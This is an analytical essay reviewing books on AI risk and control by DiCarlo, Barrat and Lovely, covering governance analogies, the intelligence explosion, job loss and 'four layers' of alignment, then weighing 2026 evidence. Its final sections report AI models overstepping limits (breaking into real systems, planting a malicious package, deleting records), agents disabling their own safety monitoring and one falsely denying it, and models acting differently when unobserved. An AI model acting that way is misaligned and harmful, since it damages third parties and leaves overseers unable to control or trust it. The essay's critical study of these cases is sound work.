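The NetGalley description overstates the role of the International Atomic Energy Agency by saying that it regulates nuclear weapons as well as nuclear energy. The agency's inspectors mainly check that countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons aren't secretly using civilian materials to do it. They don't control the arsenals of the United States or China, the two leading countries in AI. An AI agency with the same powers could check that countries unlikely to build a superintelligence weren't doing so, but it wouldn't restrain the two most likely to build one.

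The IAEA can't punish anybody either. It reports violations to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. DiCarlo names North Korea as a country that might misuse AI. North Korea threw out the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

Uranium is also easier to monitor than AI because it is hard to enrich in secret. DiCarlo asks whether advanced chips could play the same role in AI and answers "maybe yes, maybe no." Governments could track chips, as McKee proposes, but a finished model is a file that can be copied, and an inspector who counts chips may not find the copy.

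DiCarlo himself thinks the nuclear comparison has limits, because nuclear weapons are dormant until people operate them. The broadcaster Andrew Keen, summarizing an interview with him, says DiCarlo thinks AI is potentially more dangerous because it could destroy humanity without anyone's help. If so, an AI agency would have a harder job than the IAEA. A government that discovers a rival's secret bomb can still deter the rival from using it, but it can't deter a machine that has already escaped, so inspectors would have to find the AI project before it succeeded.

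The agency would still be useful even if it could enforce only a register of who is training what, and where, because no government can respond to a project it doesn't know about. But it would need power over AI projects in the United States and China, and neither country has ever given an international agency power over its nuclear weapons. DiCarlo's other remedies are easier to start on. In *The Race and the Perils of Superintelligence*, a conversation between Euchner and DiCarlo (2025), he also calls for public awareness and ethical training, so that the people building AI learn some moral reasoning before they lose control of the technology.

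### How an intelligence explosion would work

Barrat explains in much more detail how a machine could become so powerful. His title comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who broke German codes alongside Alan Turing in the Second World War. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, a chapter of his earlier book *Our Final Invention* (2013), quotes the argument Good published in 1965. It goes like this:

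1. An "ultraintelligent" machine is one that can far surpass any human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including better versions of itself.
4. Those machines would be better designers still, and they would leave human intelligence far behind.

Barrat thinks the process could begin earlier, with a machine only as smart as a human. In *How To Maintain Dominance Over Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the new book, he describes the result as a feedback loop that nobody could keep up with.

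Good's argument gives a reason to expect improvement, but it doesn't establish how much or how fast. Suppose an AI needs 12 months to design its successor, and each version does this work 1.5 times as fast as the one before. Whether progress speeds up then depends on how quickly the work gets harder. The table shows how many months each new version would take.

| New version | Each step takes the same amount of work | Each step takes 1.5 times as much work as the last | Each step takes twice as much work as the last |
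|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 12 | 21.3 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 12 | 28.4 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 12 | 37.9 |
| Total, rounded | 31 | 60 | 116 |

If the work never gets harder, there is an explosion, with waiting times shrinking so quickly that any number of versions would arrive within three years. Nothing physical can do this, because factories need time to make chips and experiments need time to run, but progress could be extremely fast before it reached those limits. If the work doubles at each step, each version takes longer than the last to produce its successor, even though it is a better designer.

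If each version works *r* times as fast as the last and each step takes *d* times as much work as the one before, then version *n* takes 12 × (*d*/*r*)ⁿ⁻¹ months. The loop speeds up only if *r* is greater than *d*, meaning that the designers improve faster than the problem gets harder.

The improvements also have to stay large. If the first new version were 50% more capable than the original, the next 25% more capable than that, the next 12.5%, and so on, the machine would keep improving forever but never reach two and a half times its starting ability.

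AI systems already help with AI research, so self-improvement is much less hypothetical than it was in 1965. But self-improvement alone doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion, because the gains must also outpace the increasing difficulty of further improvement.

How fast AI improves affects how well people can control it. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, an online introduction to the subject, describes a slow case in which some humans remain smarter than the machines for fifty years after AI reaches the level of an average person. People could use that time to test the systems, change their programming and build institutions for living with them, but they could do very little if the same change took a week.

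### From chatbots to superintelligence

Barrat spends much of the book on the AI that people already use. According to the contents list in East Carolina University's library catalogue, he has chapters on how generative AI works, why it is unreliable and its legal problems before he turns to the intelligence explosion.

In his summary of the book, Barrat complains that AI systems state falsehoods with complete confidence. His example is a chatbot citing a 2019 Stanford study by a Dr. Leah Wolfe, which found that 73% of people who eat chocolate every day have better memories. Neither the study nor Wolfe exists. Barrat seems to have made up the example, which is a little odd in a book of reporting, since real cases are easy to find. He also says that bigger models pick up skills nobody programmed into them, such as translation, and that even their designers can't explain what happens inside.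 He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that "we have absolutely no idea how it works". According to Publishers Weekly, Barrat also thinks bias and propaganda are built into these systems.

These faults support different claims. Nobody can explain how the models work, which supports the claim that known methods can't control them, because it is hard to correct something you don't understand. Bias and false answers show that companies will release products with serious flaws. This is a reason to distrust the companies, but it doesn't show that an intelligence explosion is coming. If anything, frequent errors would make one harder to start, because a system that fabricates studies might also fabricate improvements to itself.

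Barrat went further in *Our Final Invention*, arguing that because the inner workings of neural networks are a mystery, nobody can ever predict what they will do, and so they can never be "truly and verifiably 'safe.'" This doesn't follow. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, and they had a good idea of what it would do. The better reason for worry is that an advanced AI might detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which aspirin can't do.

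Barrat also argues that a superintelligence would take its instructions too literally. If asked to eliminate cancer, it might do so by eliminating people. "Common sense is not something AI has ever demonstrated," he writes. McCluskey's objection to McKee's surgery example applies here too. An AI system that can understand Asimov's laws can also understand what someone means by a cure for cancer. The example also conflicts with the rest of Barrat's argument, because a machine that could outwit all of humanity would surely know that the person who asked for a cure didn't want to die. His argument would be stronger if he said that the machine might understand the request perfectly and not care what the person wanted.

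### The slow route

The library's contents list also includes a chapter subtitled "two roads to ignition". In a passage from the book that Big Think republished, Barrat (2025) describes a slow route to the explosion, in which people lose their jobs to AI, then their money, and with it their influence over politicians. He quotes AI safety researcher Peter Park as saying that the technology companies want to "reduce the economic leverage of humans to zero." After that, ordinary people would have no way to defend their interests.

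This is a different way of losing control. Even if no AI improved itself and every AI did exactly what its owner wanted, everyone else could still lose their say.

Barrat's figures don't show that AI is already eliminating jobs, though. He presents the loss of 260,000 technology jobs in 2023 as the start of AI's effect on employment, but also says the companies haven't explained the layoffs. He then cites a Goldman Sachs warning that AI could remove or drastically affect up to 300 million jobs, and says a poll by the staffing firm Adecco suggests this could happen within five years. The poll found that 41% of executives at large organizations expected to employ fewer people because of AI. That percentage can't be used to estimate how many jobs will be lost, because an organization that cuts ten jobs counts the same as one that cuts ten thousand.

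Barrat reports that estimates of AI's effect on jobs vary a lot. He cites a Brookings Institution estimate that by 2030 AI could displace 1.3 to 2.3 million jobs in the United States and create 1.4 to 2.4 million, a slight net gain. He also cites a McKinsey Global Institute estimate that it could displace 400 to 800 million workers worldwide and create only 130 to 230 million jobs. The United States has roughly a twentieth of the world's workers, so the difference in area covered explains only a small part of the gap. Barrat doesn't ask why the estimates disagree.

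### What Barrat's interviews add

Barrat's best piece of reporting, in *Our Final Invention*, is about Good's change of mind on ultraintelligent machines. Good's 1965 paper began by saying that the survival of man depends on building one soon. Shortly after Good died at 92, Barrat went to Virginia to meet people who had known him. Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend of thirty years, remembered that he had changed his mind, and she found autobiographical notes he had written in 1998 for an award ceremony, where nobody read them aloud. In them Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction".

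Barrat made a real discovery by going there and asking. But the notes are evidence of what Good thought, not of whether he was right. Good, who came up with the idea of the intelligence explosion, came to believe that people couldn't prevent the machines from taking over "because of international competition", but he didn't say that control was impossible in principle.

Other interviews add less support to Barrat's case. The novelist Arthur C. Clarke once told him that humans steer the future because they are the most intelligent creatures, and that something more intelligent would steer it instead. This is a memorable way to put the argument, but the argument's strength doesn't depend on who made it.

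Interviews also can't show how common a view is. If only one in a hundred of the 2,700 AI researchers in the survey cited earlier were terrified, that would still be 27 people, enough for a book. Someone who read only interviews with those 27 could think the whole field was terrified.

Reviewers of *The Intelligence Explosion* split on whether this matters. Kirkus recommended the book to people who wonder why so many respected researchers are alarmed, and praised its plentiful notes, which fill 37 pages. It called the book "passionate and unapologetically skeptical of industry motivations" and credited Barrat with acknowledging AI's benefits in medicine and science. Publishers Weekly found few alternative perspectives and concluded that the book "frightens more than it convinces." The two reviews can both be right, because a book can explain well why some experts are worried without helping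 readers much to decide whether the worry is justified.

### Is Barrat more curious about disagreement now?

Peter McCluskey (2014) had made a similar complaint more than a decade earlier in his review of *Our Final Invention*. He wrote that Barrat was "insufficiently curious" about why many AI experts disagreed with him, and so would do little to change the minds of people who already had opinions. In McCluskey's view, Barrat treated critics as unable or unwilling to think clearly. In McCluskey's experience, critics who ignored one step of the argument had often considered and rejected another, so they saw no point in going further.

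McCluskey thought Barrat's weakest claim was that an AGI might become superintelligent within hours. Many people who had worked on AGI thought this too unlikely to deserve much attention, and Barrat gave them no reason to reconsider. McCluskey also noticed that all of Barrat's examples of a more advanced group meeting a less advanced one involved Europeans and Native Americans. Barrat could have considered Japan, which fared better when it emerged from centuries of isolation.

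The reviewer on Scientific American's blog network, who disclosed knowing Barrat personally, was kinder. She or he loved the interviews and thought they humanized the field, but wasn't sure Barrat was right about where things were heading, and pointed out that most AI researchers at the time dismissed the idea of an AI takeover.

Barrat's new book handles speed better than his earlier one. It offers a slow route through job losses to readers who never believed in an intelligence explosion over a weekend. Expert opinion has also shifted. Barrat can now cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, among those who think machines might take over, so he has less need to explain why experts don't listen.

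Barrat takes little interest in people who disagree with him. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, told a television interviewer that AI tools are fundamentally labour-replacing if left to the market, and that people have to think hard about this "over many decades". Barrat jokes that Suleyman probably added the decades to avoid being pelted with smartphones, but Suleyman may simply have believed it. Barrat replies that most experts expect it sooner, and doesn't ask why Suleyman might think otherwise.

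Barrat also quotes Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who argued in a 2023 public debate that AI does not pose an existential threat. She says that physical interaction with the world is a fundamental part of human intelligence. For her, this is a reason to doubt that today's systems are close to thinking like people. Barrat treats it as a hint about what engineers should add next, and moves on to systems that take in images, video and sensor data. He may be right that they'll add it, but he doesn't mention here that Mitchell disagrees with him about the danger. So the new book answers McCluskey's objection about speed, but mostly not the one about curiosity.

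### What ethics and reporting can each show

The Scientific American reviewer also complained that only about half a chapter of *Our Final Invention* discussed what anyone could do. Barrat's summary of the new book is also brief on this. He calls for clear standards and precautions for AI development, and for strong oversight, regulation and transparency, but he doesn't say there what the standards should require or who should enforce them. DiCarlo's proposal for an agency has many problems, but it is more specific.

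DiCarlo's training helps him most with the question of who gets to decide, which facts alone can't settle. He told Jacobsen that only about 400 people were working to raise the alarm, that most of the world had no idea what the companies were attempting, and that people would be furious if they learned after a disaster that they'd had no say. Like Yampolskiy's point about consent, this argument doesn't depend on consciousness or on a forecast of two to ten years, but it does require the danger to be real, which ethics can't establish.

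Barrat's reporting supports the claim that rivalry will lead companies to neglect safety. He writes that Microsoft fired its entire team responsible for guiding ethical AI innovation, and that Google and Microsoft both cut trust and safety staff as recently as March 2024. But trust and safety staff mostly deal with things like abuse and harmful content, so these cuts don't show whether anyone, with any amount of staff, could have learned to control a superintelligence.

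## Why does Lovely say that solving alignment would not be enough?

In *Obsolete* (2026), Garrison Lovely argues that AI companies are trying to build a machine that replaces human workers, and that such a machine could be a disaster for most people even if it did exactly what its owners told it to. He would therefore still be worried if someone found a reliable way to make a superintelligence do what people want, whereas McKee, DiCarlo and Barrat would be relieved.

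### A machine that makes labour

Lovely thinks the term "artificial general intelligence" leads people to ask whether a computer could have a mind like theirs, when they should ask what it would do. He renames AGI "the Obsoleting Machine", a machine that produces labour. He calls the effort to build it "the Obsoleting Project", and told McKenzie that this includes the chipmaker Nvidia as well as the AI companies.

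Owners have been replacing workers with machines for centuries. Tractors put farm workers out of work, but people found other jobs that tractors couldn't do. An Obsoleting Machine could do those jobs too. If it does for $3 an hour what a person does for $30, employers won't hire the person, and the money that used to go to workers will go to whoever owns the machine. Lovely expects output to soar and wages to "crater", though he admits it won't be quite that simple.

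People can keep their jobs even if machines are better at everything. If an hour of machine time earns $500 designing drugs, nobody will use it to answer the phone. But this protects receptionists only while machines are scarce. As companies build more of them, the most anyone will pay a receptionist for an hour's work falls towards the $3 it costs to run a machine for that hour. So Lovely's argument would hold even if people still had jobs, as long as most of them earned too little to live on.

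Lovely's argument does depend on the machine being able to do nearly every kind of work. McKenzie wasn't convinced that the machine produces labour, and preferred to say that you turn a crank and "cognition comes out". Cognition alone can't unblock a drain or lift a patient out of bed, so people who do physical work would keep some bargaining power, at least until someone built good enough robots.

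The writer Cory Doctorow rejects the forecast more thoroughly. In *Human cost of AI bubble outweighs tech's potential*, Field (2026) reports that Doctorow thinks technology companies are selling investors and bosses a "scammy story" that AI can replace workers. Doctorow calls someone who is helped by a machine a "centaur" and someone who has to help a machine a "reverse centaur". On this view, being made by their bosses to assist AI is a greater danger to workers than being replaced by it.

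Lovely replies that sceptics like this confuse whether AI is good for the world with whether it works. He told McKenzie that many people on the left dislike Sam Altman and Elon Musk, and that their dislike carries over to the technology. To show how quickly AI has improved, he compares the deep learning era to a person born in 2012 who could barely manage a sentence at six but wrote passable code at twelve. He asks what jobs will be left in 2034, when children born in 2012 finish college. The comparison doesn't tell us much about 2034, though, because people don't keep growing at the same rate after fourteen, and AI's progress may slow too.

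Lovely's other evidence is the companies' own statements of their goals. OpenAI's charter makes AGI the company's goal and defines it by how well it does people's work. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review by Christopher Webb, grants that talk of a tiny group trying to make everyone obsolete might sound "tendentious at best". But the charter shows what OpenAI wants, even if it doesn't show whether the company can achieve it.

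Webb also describes a friend, a software engineer, whose colleagues now ask "Why don't you just give it to Claude?" whenever a problem has stumped the team for more than a few minutes. Claude usually solves it. The friend still has a job but no longer feels that his colleagues see him as an authority. Both Doctorow and Lovely could use his experience to support their arguments.

### Four layers of alignment

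AI researchers usually use "alignment" to mean getting a machine to do what its makers want, and sometimes also making sure its makers want the right things. Lovely adds two more layers, one about companies and one about countries, and calls the combination the "Alignment Polycrisis".

The *technical* layer is getting a machine to do what its developers want. Companies train chatbots partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The companies want helpful answers, but users also give a thumbs up to flattery, so the chatbots learn to flatter.

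The *normative* layer is wanting the right things. Suppose a health insurer tells its AI to find a plausible reason to refuse every expensive scan, and the AI does this very well. Nothing has gone wrong technically, but patients don't get their scans. A patient could use an equally obedient AI to write an appeal. McKenzie heard from someone who had done much the same after an insurer refused to pay for an MRI. Both AIs would be following instructions, and we couldn't use technical alignment work to decide which of them ought to win.

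The *economic* layer is the pressure on companies to do only as much alignment as pays. For example, a company might be able to make its chatbot safer in two ways, each costing $10 million. One prevents wrong answers and brings in $30 million of extra sales. The other stops the chatbot from helping fraudsters, which would save the public $100 million but earn the company only $2 million. The company would pay for only the first, because adding the second would leave it $8 million less to spend on its next model. Lovely encountered a small example of this kind of harm himself when a phishing message led him to a website that looked to him like Claude's work.

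The *geopolitical* layer is the fear of foreign rivals. Lovely says people often invoke this fear cynically, and that it drives a race that wouldn't otherwise happen. A simple game shows how the fear could cause a race between two countries that would both rather stop, if each fears stopping alone. The numbers are how much one country values each outcome.

| | The other country stops | The other country races |
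|---|---|---|
| We stop | 4 | 0 |
| We race | 3 | 2 |

If a government thinks the other will stop with probability *p*, it expects 4*p* from stopping and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing. Stopping is better only if *p* is more than two thirds. So if each government is 60% confident that the other will stop, both will race, even though both would prefer that neither did. Inspections that raised their confidence to 70% would lead both to stop.

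This works only if the countries are racing out of fear. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, because the winner could dominate the world, each government would do better by racing however much it trusted the other. Lovely's description of the race as self-fulfilling assumes something like the numbers in the table, and it is hard to know whether those numbers fit the United States and China.

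### Is alignment neither necessary nor sufficient?

Lovely is right that solving alignment isn't enough to deal with the Obsoleting Project, at least if "alignment" means only the technical part. If an obedient machine did everybody's job, its owners would still end up with the money. A government could tax them and share the proceeds, and with good enough politics such a machine might be wonderful. But workers have usually won such concessions partly because owners needed their labor, and the machine's owners would no longer need it.

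Aligning a model also doesn't help much if someone else undoes the work. In the interview with McKenzie, Lovely said that when a company releases a model whose weights anyone can download, people strip out its ethical training, often on the same day and for almost nothing. They then publish the altered model, which will help someone make a bomb.

The claim fails, though, if "alignment" includes all four layers. If machines did what people wanted, people wanted the right things, companies had no reason to cut corners and countries didn't race, it is hard to see what problem would remain. So Lovely's claim is that most safety researchers work on only part of the problem.

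Lovely also says that alignment isn't *necessary*. This is true only while the halt lasts, because there is no machine to align. Lovely would allow companies to build it later if they won the public's agreement and then showed that it was safe enough. They could hardly show this without solving technical alignment, or at least making a lot of progress on it.

The extra layers also don't make the technical one any easier. According to Jacobin, Lovely thinks competitive pressure, concentrated power and a lack of accountability cause both AI's present harms, such as chatbots encouraging teenagers to kill themselves, and its possible catastrophes. These probably do make both worse. But no economic reform would remove the technical danger, because even a single careful laboratory with no rivals could build a superintelligence that it didn't know how to control.

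### "Just unplug it"

Lovely names one chapter "Just unplug it", after the most common reply to people who worry about AI. The next chapter, "Increasingly Smart Sociopaths", covers the models' bad behaviour.

McKee answered the suggestion that people could just unplug a dangerous AI by pointing out that they can't easily switch off something they depend on. Lovely's wider argument adds that whoever can shut the AI down must also want to. A company has a strong reason to keep running an AI that is misbehaving slightly but earning billions, and a government that fears China also has a reason to keep it running. If strangers have already downloaded the model, no single switch can turn off every copy.

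Deception makes this worse, because a model that behaves well whenever someone is checking gives its owners no reason to unplug it. Competition may also lead companies to keep a dishonest model that makes a lot of money longer than an honest one that doesn't, as often happens with employees. Someone could still order a shutdown early, before the model was too profitable or too widely copied, and this is more or less what Lovely wants.

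### The case for stopping

While working on the book, Lovely first looked for milder proposals than stopping, such as building a "pause button", that wouldn't get him written off as naive. He eventually decided that only stopping would avoid all the dangers he had described.

Lovely gave McKenzie two reasons: the project is dangerous, and it is "democratically illegitimate". He thinks companies should have to persuade the public first, instead of going ahead and asking for forgiveness afterwards. Chatbots are among the fastest-growing products ever, but someone who uses one to write to their bank hasn't agreed to let its makers replace everyone's labour. Lovely also notes that people have little choice about some of the AI they meet, such as the Gemini button that flashes in Google Docs.

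The argument from consent also has a weakness. Nobody voted on electricity or the internet either, and few people wish they had waited for a vote. Lovely has to appeal to AGI's danger to explain why it is different, so his two reasons aren't really separate.

Lovely doesn't want to stop all AI. He wants more tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and he blames many of the industry's present harms on a lack of regulation. For almost 150 years, he says, American governments usually set up an expert agency when an important new industry appeared, as they did for railways and radio. Software never got one because it emerged in the 1970s, just as deregulation became popular. A Hoover Institution essay, written before the book came out, argued that Lovely had taken one side in a misleading choice between machines and humans, and that AI's meaning will depend on the uses people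 design for it. Lovely would probably agree with most of that, since he wants to keep the good uses.

Where to draw the line is harder to say. AlphaFold does one thing, so it's easy to allow. But one of Lovely's examples of AI doing good is the policy analyst Matt Bruenig making labour board records easy to search with Claude Code, a product of one of the companies Lovely wants to stop. A halt on more powerful general models would let Bruenig keep the tool, but a ban on general models would take it away. McKenzie also pointed out that AlphaFold isn't fully separate from the danger, because the same kind of knowledge is relevant to biological weapons.

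McKenzie doubted that politicians would regulate AI prudently, since many of them don't understand the technology and some want to hurt the industry. Lovely answered that the politicians who regulated nuclear power didn't understand fission very well either, and nuclear power became very safe. McKenzie replied with an old joke that if America's nuclear regulator had spent forty years trying to freeze the industry, it wouldn't have had to do much differently. The joke is a complaint about how a useful industry was regulated, but it is almost encouraging for people who want to stop an industry, because it suggests that regulation can do so.

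*The Perils of Pausing AI*, in the Washington Free Beacon, objects that the safety movement's ideas can't meaningfully reduce the risks of AI, however real those risks are. This objection is fair against a pause that only some companies observe, but weaker against a halt that binds everyone. Someone would still have to explain how to achieve such a halt.

### Who finds this convincing?

Lovely divides the debate into three camps. "Worriers" think AGI is possible and dangerous, "accelerationists" think it is possible and want it quickly, and "critics" doubt that it is possible and see talk of it as hype. He calls himself a "reformer" and hopes to bring worriers and critics together. These two camps often assume they must compete for attention, but he cites research in which people who saw arguments about extinction became more worried about it without becoming less worried about AI's present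 harms.

Reviewers have liked this part of the book. Jacobin's Webb thinks Lovely takes apart most of the three camps' arguments "very successfully", but notes that he looks at obsolescence from above rather than from workers' point of view. Vox interviewed him under the headline "The people who fear AI are wasting time fighting each other". The interview's author, Marina Bolotnikova, says he "transcends the warring tribes", according to an extract on Lovely's website. The site also quotes Publishers Weekly, which called the book "a disquieting debut" with enough evidence to make AI enthusiasts "want to burn their electronics". That is much warmer than its verdicts on DiCarlo and Barrat, but authors choose such extracts to sell books and leave out complaints.

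Gregory Conti, a Princeton political theorist and editor at large at Compact, wrote about the subject there in "Big Tech's War on Human Achievement". He also supplied a blurb calling *Obsolete* "easily the most important book in the world right now". Jacobin has published Lovely's own articles. So the early praise comes from quite different political directions, but some of it comes from sources with ties to Lovely or the book.

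### Did the Nuclear Freeze change Reagan's policy?

Lovely needs to show that ordinary people can stop something this big, and he says he first had to convince himself. The Nuclear Freeze, an American movement of the early 1980s, persuaded him. He credits it with making President Ronald Reagan reverse his position on arms control.

In *Freeze AI!*, an article for The Nation, Lovely (2026) recounts that Reagan took office in 1981 as a longtime critic of arms control, and that one of his defence officials said the country could recover from an all-out nuclear war in two to four years. In 1980, Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student, had proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Earlier campaigns had used technical arguments against one weapon at a time, and she thought the public would much prefer a simple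 proposal that bound both sides.

In November 1980, voters in three western Massachusetts districts backed a nuclear weapons freeze with 59% of the vote, in places that Reagan carried. The freeze won in 59 of 62 towns, according to Evangelista (2026) in *Dr Strangelove Lives On*. In June 1982, about a million people marched to New York's Central Park. Later referendums covered roughly a third of the American electorate and passed almost everywhere. The coalition included retired admirals, Hollywood celebrities, labour unions and the Catholic bishops, and Lovely wants a similar alliance against the AI companies.

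The historian Lawrence Wittner supports part of Lovely's claim. In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, he writes that Reagan fought the Freeze hard, lobbying Congress against it and saying in November 1982 that "Soviet agents" had instigated it. But Reagan's administration also adapted its arms control policy to the antinuclear mood. One conservative activist complained that the peace movement had "co-opted the administration", which Wittner considers an exaggeration.

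The American movement can't take all the credit, though. Wittner, in *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement on the Administration*, finds the first signs of an effect in early 1981, more than a year before the march in New York, when West European leaders were pressing Reagan to resume talks about missiles in Europe. *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti nuclear movement* dates the White House's serious concern about American protesters to the spring of 1982, when officials set up a group to counter the Freeze's influence on public opinion. Governments don't usually do this about movements they consider harmless, but they also try publicity campaigns when they would rather not change their policy.

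Historians disagree about how much the movement mattered, and both sides have their biases. Peterson (2011) observes in *Peace through strength* that Reagan's historians mostly play down the political threat from the Freeze, while former members' memoirs dominate the movement's own history. Forsberg also argued for armies that could defend their own territory but not attack anyone else's, and Evangelista describes how these ideas caught on in Moscow after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. If this influence in Moscow was the movement's most important achievement, campaigners against AGI may need to persuade people in Beijing as well as Washington.

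Reagan never agreed to a freeze. The United States began putting new missiles in Europe in late 1983. The Democratic Party put the freeze in its 1984 platform, as Wittner notes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, but Reagan won 49 states that year. In 1987 he and Gorbachev signed a treaty that abolished a class of missiles. So the Freeze is a good precedent for pushing a hostile government into negotiations, but a much weaker one for stopping a technology.

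Some people draw the opposite lesson from the same events. Responding to a group that wants to freeze AI development, Rothman (2026) recalls in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* that Charles Krauthammer called the original Freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Many of Reagan's admirers believe that his military build-up brought the Soviets to the table. If they are right, racing harder first might be the way to get an agreement on AI, which would be an alarming policy if the race itself could end in disaster.

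A treaty could also take too long. Forsberg published her call in April 1980, and Reagan and Gorbachev signed their treaty in December 1987, seven years and eight months later. At the same speed, a movement that began with Lovely's article in September 2026 would get its treaty in May 2034, when his children of 2012 were finishing college. Lovely could reply that protests against AI had already begun by the time of his article, and that Reagan's policy started to shift long before he signed the treaty. But nuclear weapons mostly sat in their silos while the two sides talked, whereas AI companies would keep improving their models during negotiations.

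## Which of the books' claims can be tested, and how have they fared?

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody can test whether people could control one. Nor can anyone yet test DiCarlo's suggestion that a very advanced AI might become conscious and disobey, or Barrat's view that a superintelligence would probably destroy humanity. But the books also make claims about the AI that companies are building now, and by December 2026 there was a good deal of evidence about four of them:

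- AI systems sometimes act against their developers' intentions.
- Developers can't fully understand or verify the systems they build.
- People's control over AI weakens as AI becomes more capable.
- AI will improve quickly, partly because AI will speed up AI research.

Even if all four are true, a superintelligence might behave differently from today's systems. Failures to control today's systems are weak evidence that nobody can ever control a superintelligence, but they are a good reason not to let the developers of those systems start building one now.

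### Do AI systems act against their developers' intentions?

The best-documented cases come from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In September 2026, the company published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Each test required the model to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target's machine. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave it access.

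In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most people install Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used information from one of them to get into a security company's database. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise because the names matched. It did this without checking, and deleted some of the company's records. An unreleased research model stopped its attack after identifying the systems as real. This may have been luck, because it usually continued the attack when researchers reran it from earlier points.

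Anthropic changed its explanation of what caused the incidents. Its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), came out on 30 July and treated them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they had reached was a simulation. According to a critic's list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company also told Congress that the misconfiguration was to blame, and later backed away from that claim.

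By September, Anthropic had decided that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. Its researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model then mentioned possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames recklessness in pursuing the task and "biased reasoning", meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue.

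These incidents support the claim that AI systems act against their developers' intentions, but not its more dramatic versions. The testers had told the models to carry out a cyberattack and had left off the safeguards that customers' versions have. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other models or tried to hide what it had done. The models behaved much more like the spaceship in DiCarlo's cartoon, which harms strangers while guarding its passenger, than like a rebellious machine.

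The misconfiguration doesn't explain everything, either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it still took a series of unauthorized actions.

It is hard to say how common this behaviour is. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. A much wider search later found nothing else as serious except the fourth incident. But when researchers imitated the situation Mythos 5 had been in, the model was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time. A failure that is very rare overall can be likely in particular circumstances, so a low average rate is not very reassuring, especially if nobody knows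 what those circumstances are.

The fourth incident also shows why an off switch isn't enough. It happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August. The runs in these incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so there was plenty of time to stop the model, but nobody knew there was a reason to.

OpenAI has had similar trouble, and by mid-October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In the two cases most relevant to control, described in ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied having done it. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. Even if the agents intended no sabotage,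 weakened monitoring could let a serious problem go unnoticed. The false denial is also harder to explain as benign.

On the other side, AI models have become good at working out what people mean. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and it only occasionally misread nuanced instructions. This fits McCluskey's point that recent models understand Asimov's laws better than most people do.

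But a model can understand a rule and still break it. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 talked itself into fixing prices in a business exercise after earlier calling the practice unethical. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that today's models mostly pursue *apparent* success at their tasks because of a jumble of habits that worked in training. On this view, the models have no coherent hostile plan, but the problem would still end in catastrophe if nobody solved it. McKee's messy closet fits this failure better than any story about a machine that misunderstands its orders.

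### Can developers understand and verify what they build?

Stuart Russell's remark, quoted by Barrat, that nobody has any idea how these models work is now too strong. A neural network consists of many simple units called neurons, each of which combines numbers from other neurons and passes on the result. Researchers have usually thought that a single neuron responds to unrelated concepts, perhaps both cats and mortgage rates. If so, studying neurons one at a time wouldn't reveal much.

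In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata argues that this picture is mostly wrong. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if you count a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* (2026), researchers at Anthropic similarly found that a neuron rarely contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

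If these results hold for other models, they will make those models easier to study, but they don't yet let anyone predict what a model will do. A person who knew the job of every employee at a bank still couldn't tell whether the bank would commit fraud, because that depends on what the employees do together. A finding about 90% of the neurons in one present-day model also can't refute Yampolskiy's claim, which is about *complete* understanding of a superintelligence.

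A more useful test is whether developers can answer particular questions about their models. One important question was whether Mythos 5 really took the internet for a simulation. To find out, Anthropic's researchers read the model's written reasoning, reran it from different points and examined its internal activity. The internal evidence only "weakly" suggested that the model was sometimes less sure than it claimed. Asking the model didn't settle the question either, because it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

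The researchers also searched the training data for the source of the biased reasoning. They found no single cause, but adding more alignment training reduced the biased reasoning. The search came before the two papers on neurons, so later methods may do better. But Anthropic couldn't fully explain the behavior even though it had the model, the training data and a strong reason to find out.

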